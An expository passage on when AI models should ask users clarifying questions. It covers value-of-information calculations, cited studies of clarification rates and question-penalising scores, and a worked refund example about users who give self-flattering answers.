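*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to assistants built on language models. The assistant lists several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how well it could act after each one, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result exceeds the value of acting at once.

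On a set of household planning tasks, the program satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. A program trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The first program also did about 6 percentage points better than always asking. The users were language models that had been told what they wanted, so the experiment doesn't show how well the program works with people who are unsure of their own wishes or would rather not reveal them.

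Current systems may ask for clarification too rarely. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on instructions to place one of several similar pieces. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in fewer than 9 percent of turns. GPT-5 asked more often. With pictured pieces, it asked in 22 percent of the turns where the person then chose the wrong piece and 11 percent of those where the person chose correctly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked less as they spent more effort on reasoning.

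The way developers score assistants can also discourage questions. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that asks once at every step and is always right scores 0.5, while one that never asks and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.6. The score gives all mistakes the same weight. That may be reasonable for fetching a cup, but giving away 5,000 by mistake is much worse than giving away 5.

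Asking is less useful if the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. In a second set of tasks, where users could reject an answer and explain what was wrong, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program often found that asking had no advantage over acting and waiting for a correction. With Mara's refund, how easily she can correct the assistant depends on which error it makes. If it keeps the money and tells her, she can still send Jon his half tomorrow. If it sends Jon 50, she would have to ask for the money back, which someone concerned about her image is unlikely to do. Her silence after a gift is therefore weak evidence that she approved of it.

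### Whether to believe her answer

Mara may flatter herself when she answers the question about the refund, just as she may have when she explained why she gave Jon 50. Suppose 90 percent of inequity-averse people and 80 percent of image-conscious people would tell the assistant to share the refund. If Mara says "share", the probability that she is inequity-averse rises only from 70 to 72 percent. If she says "keep", it falls to 54 percent. Both figures are below the 83 percent at which giving becomes the better choice, so the assistant keeps the refund whatever she says, and asking her wastes her time.

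Shared goals don't remove this problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the assistance game as a signalling game, in which a sender who knows her own tastes sends a message to a receiver. The assistant, unlike receivers in general, tries to maximize the sender's utility, but she can still have a reason to mislead it. If her utility includes the assistant's opinion of her, a message that makes her look good benefits her directly, even when it leads to a worse decision about the money.

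The assistant can reduce the bias by asking for an instruction that it will carry out, instead of an explanation. An image-conscious Mara who says "share" then loses 50, so she will say it only if she values the assistant's good opinion at more than 50. Fickinger and colleagues explore a similar effect when several people demonstrate their preferences to a robot. To mislead the robot, they have to choose an option that is worse for them, which reduces their incentive to do so.

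Suppose the proportion of image-conscious people who say "share" drops from 80 to 20 percent when the instruction is binding. The answer "share" now raises the probability of inequity aversion to 91 percent, and the assistant gives. The answer "keep" lowers it to 23 percent, and the assistant keeps the money. Asking reduces the expected loss from 7 to 3.7 points. This saves 3.3 points, which justifies losing 2 points to the interruption.

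The assistant also has a reason to follow Mara's instruction even if she gave it to look good. Sen argued that a single ranking of outcomes is not enough to describe a person, and proposed metarankings, which rank the preferences themselves. Mara may tend to keep money when nobody is watching and still wish she were someone who shares it. Her answer would then be a fair statement of what she wants the assistant to do, even though it poorly predicts what she does in private. She should be able to change the instruction at any time, without giving a reason or letting anyone else see the change, and the assistant should follow the new instruction.
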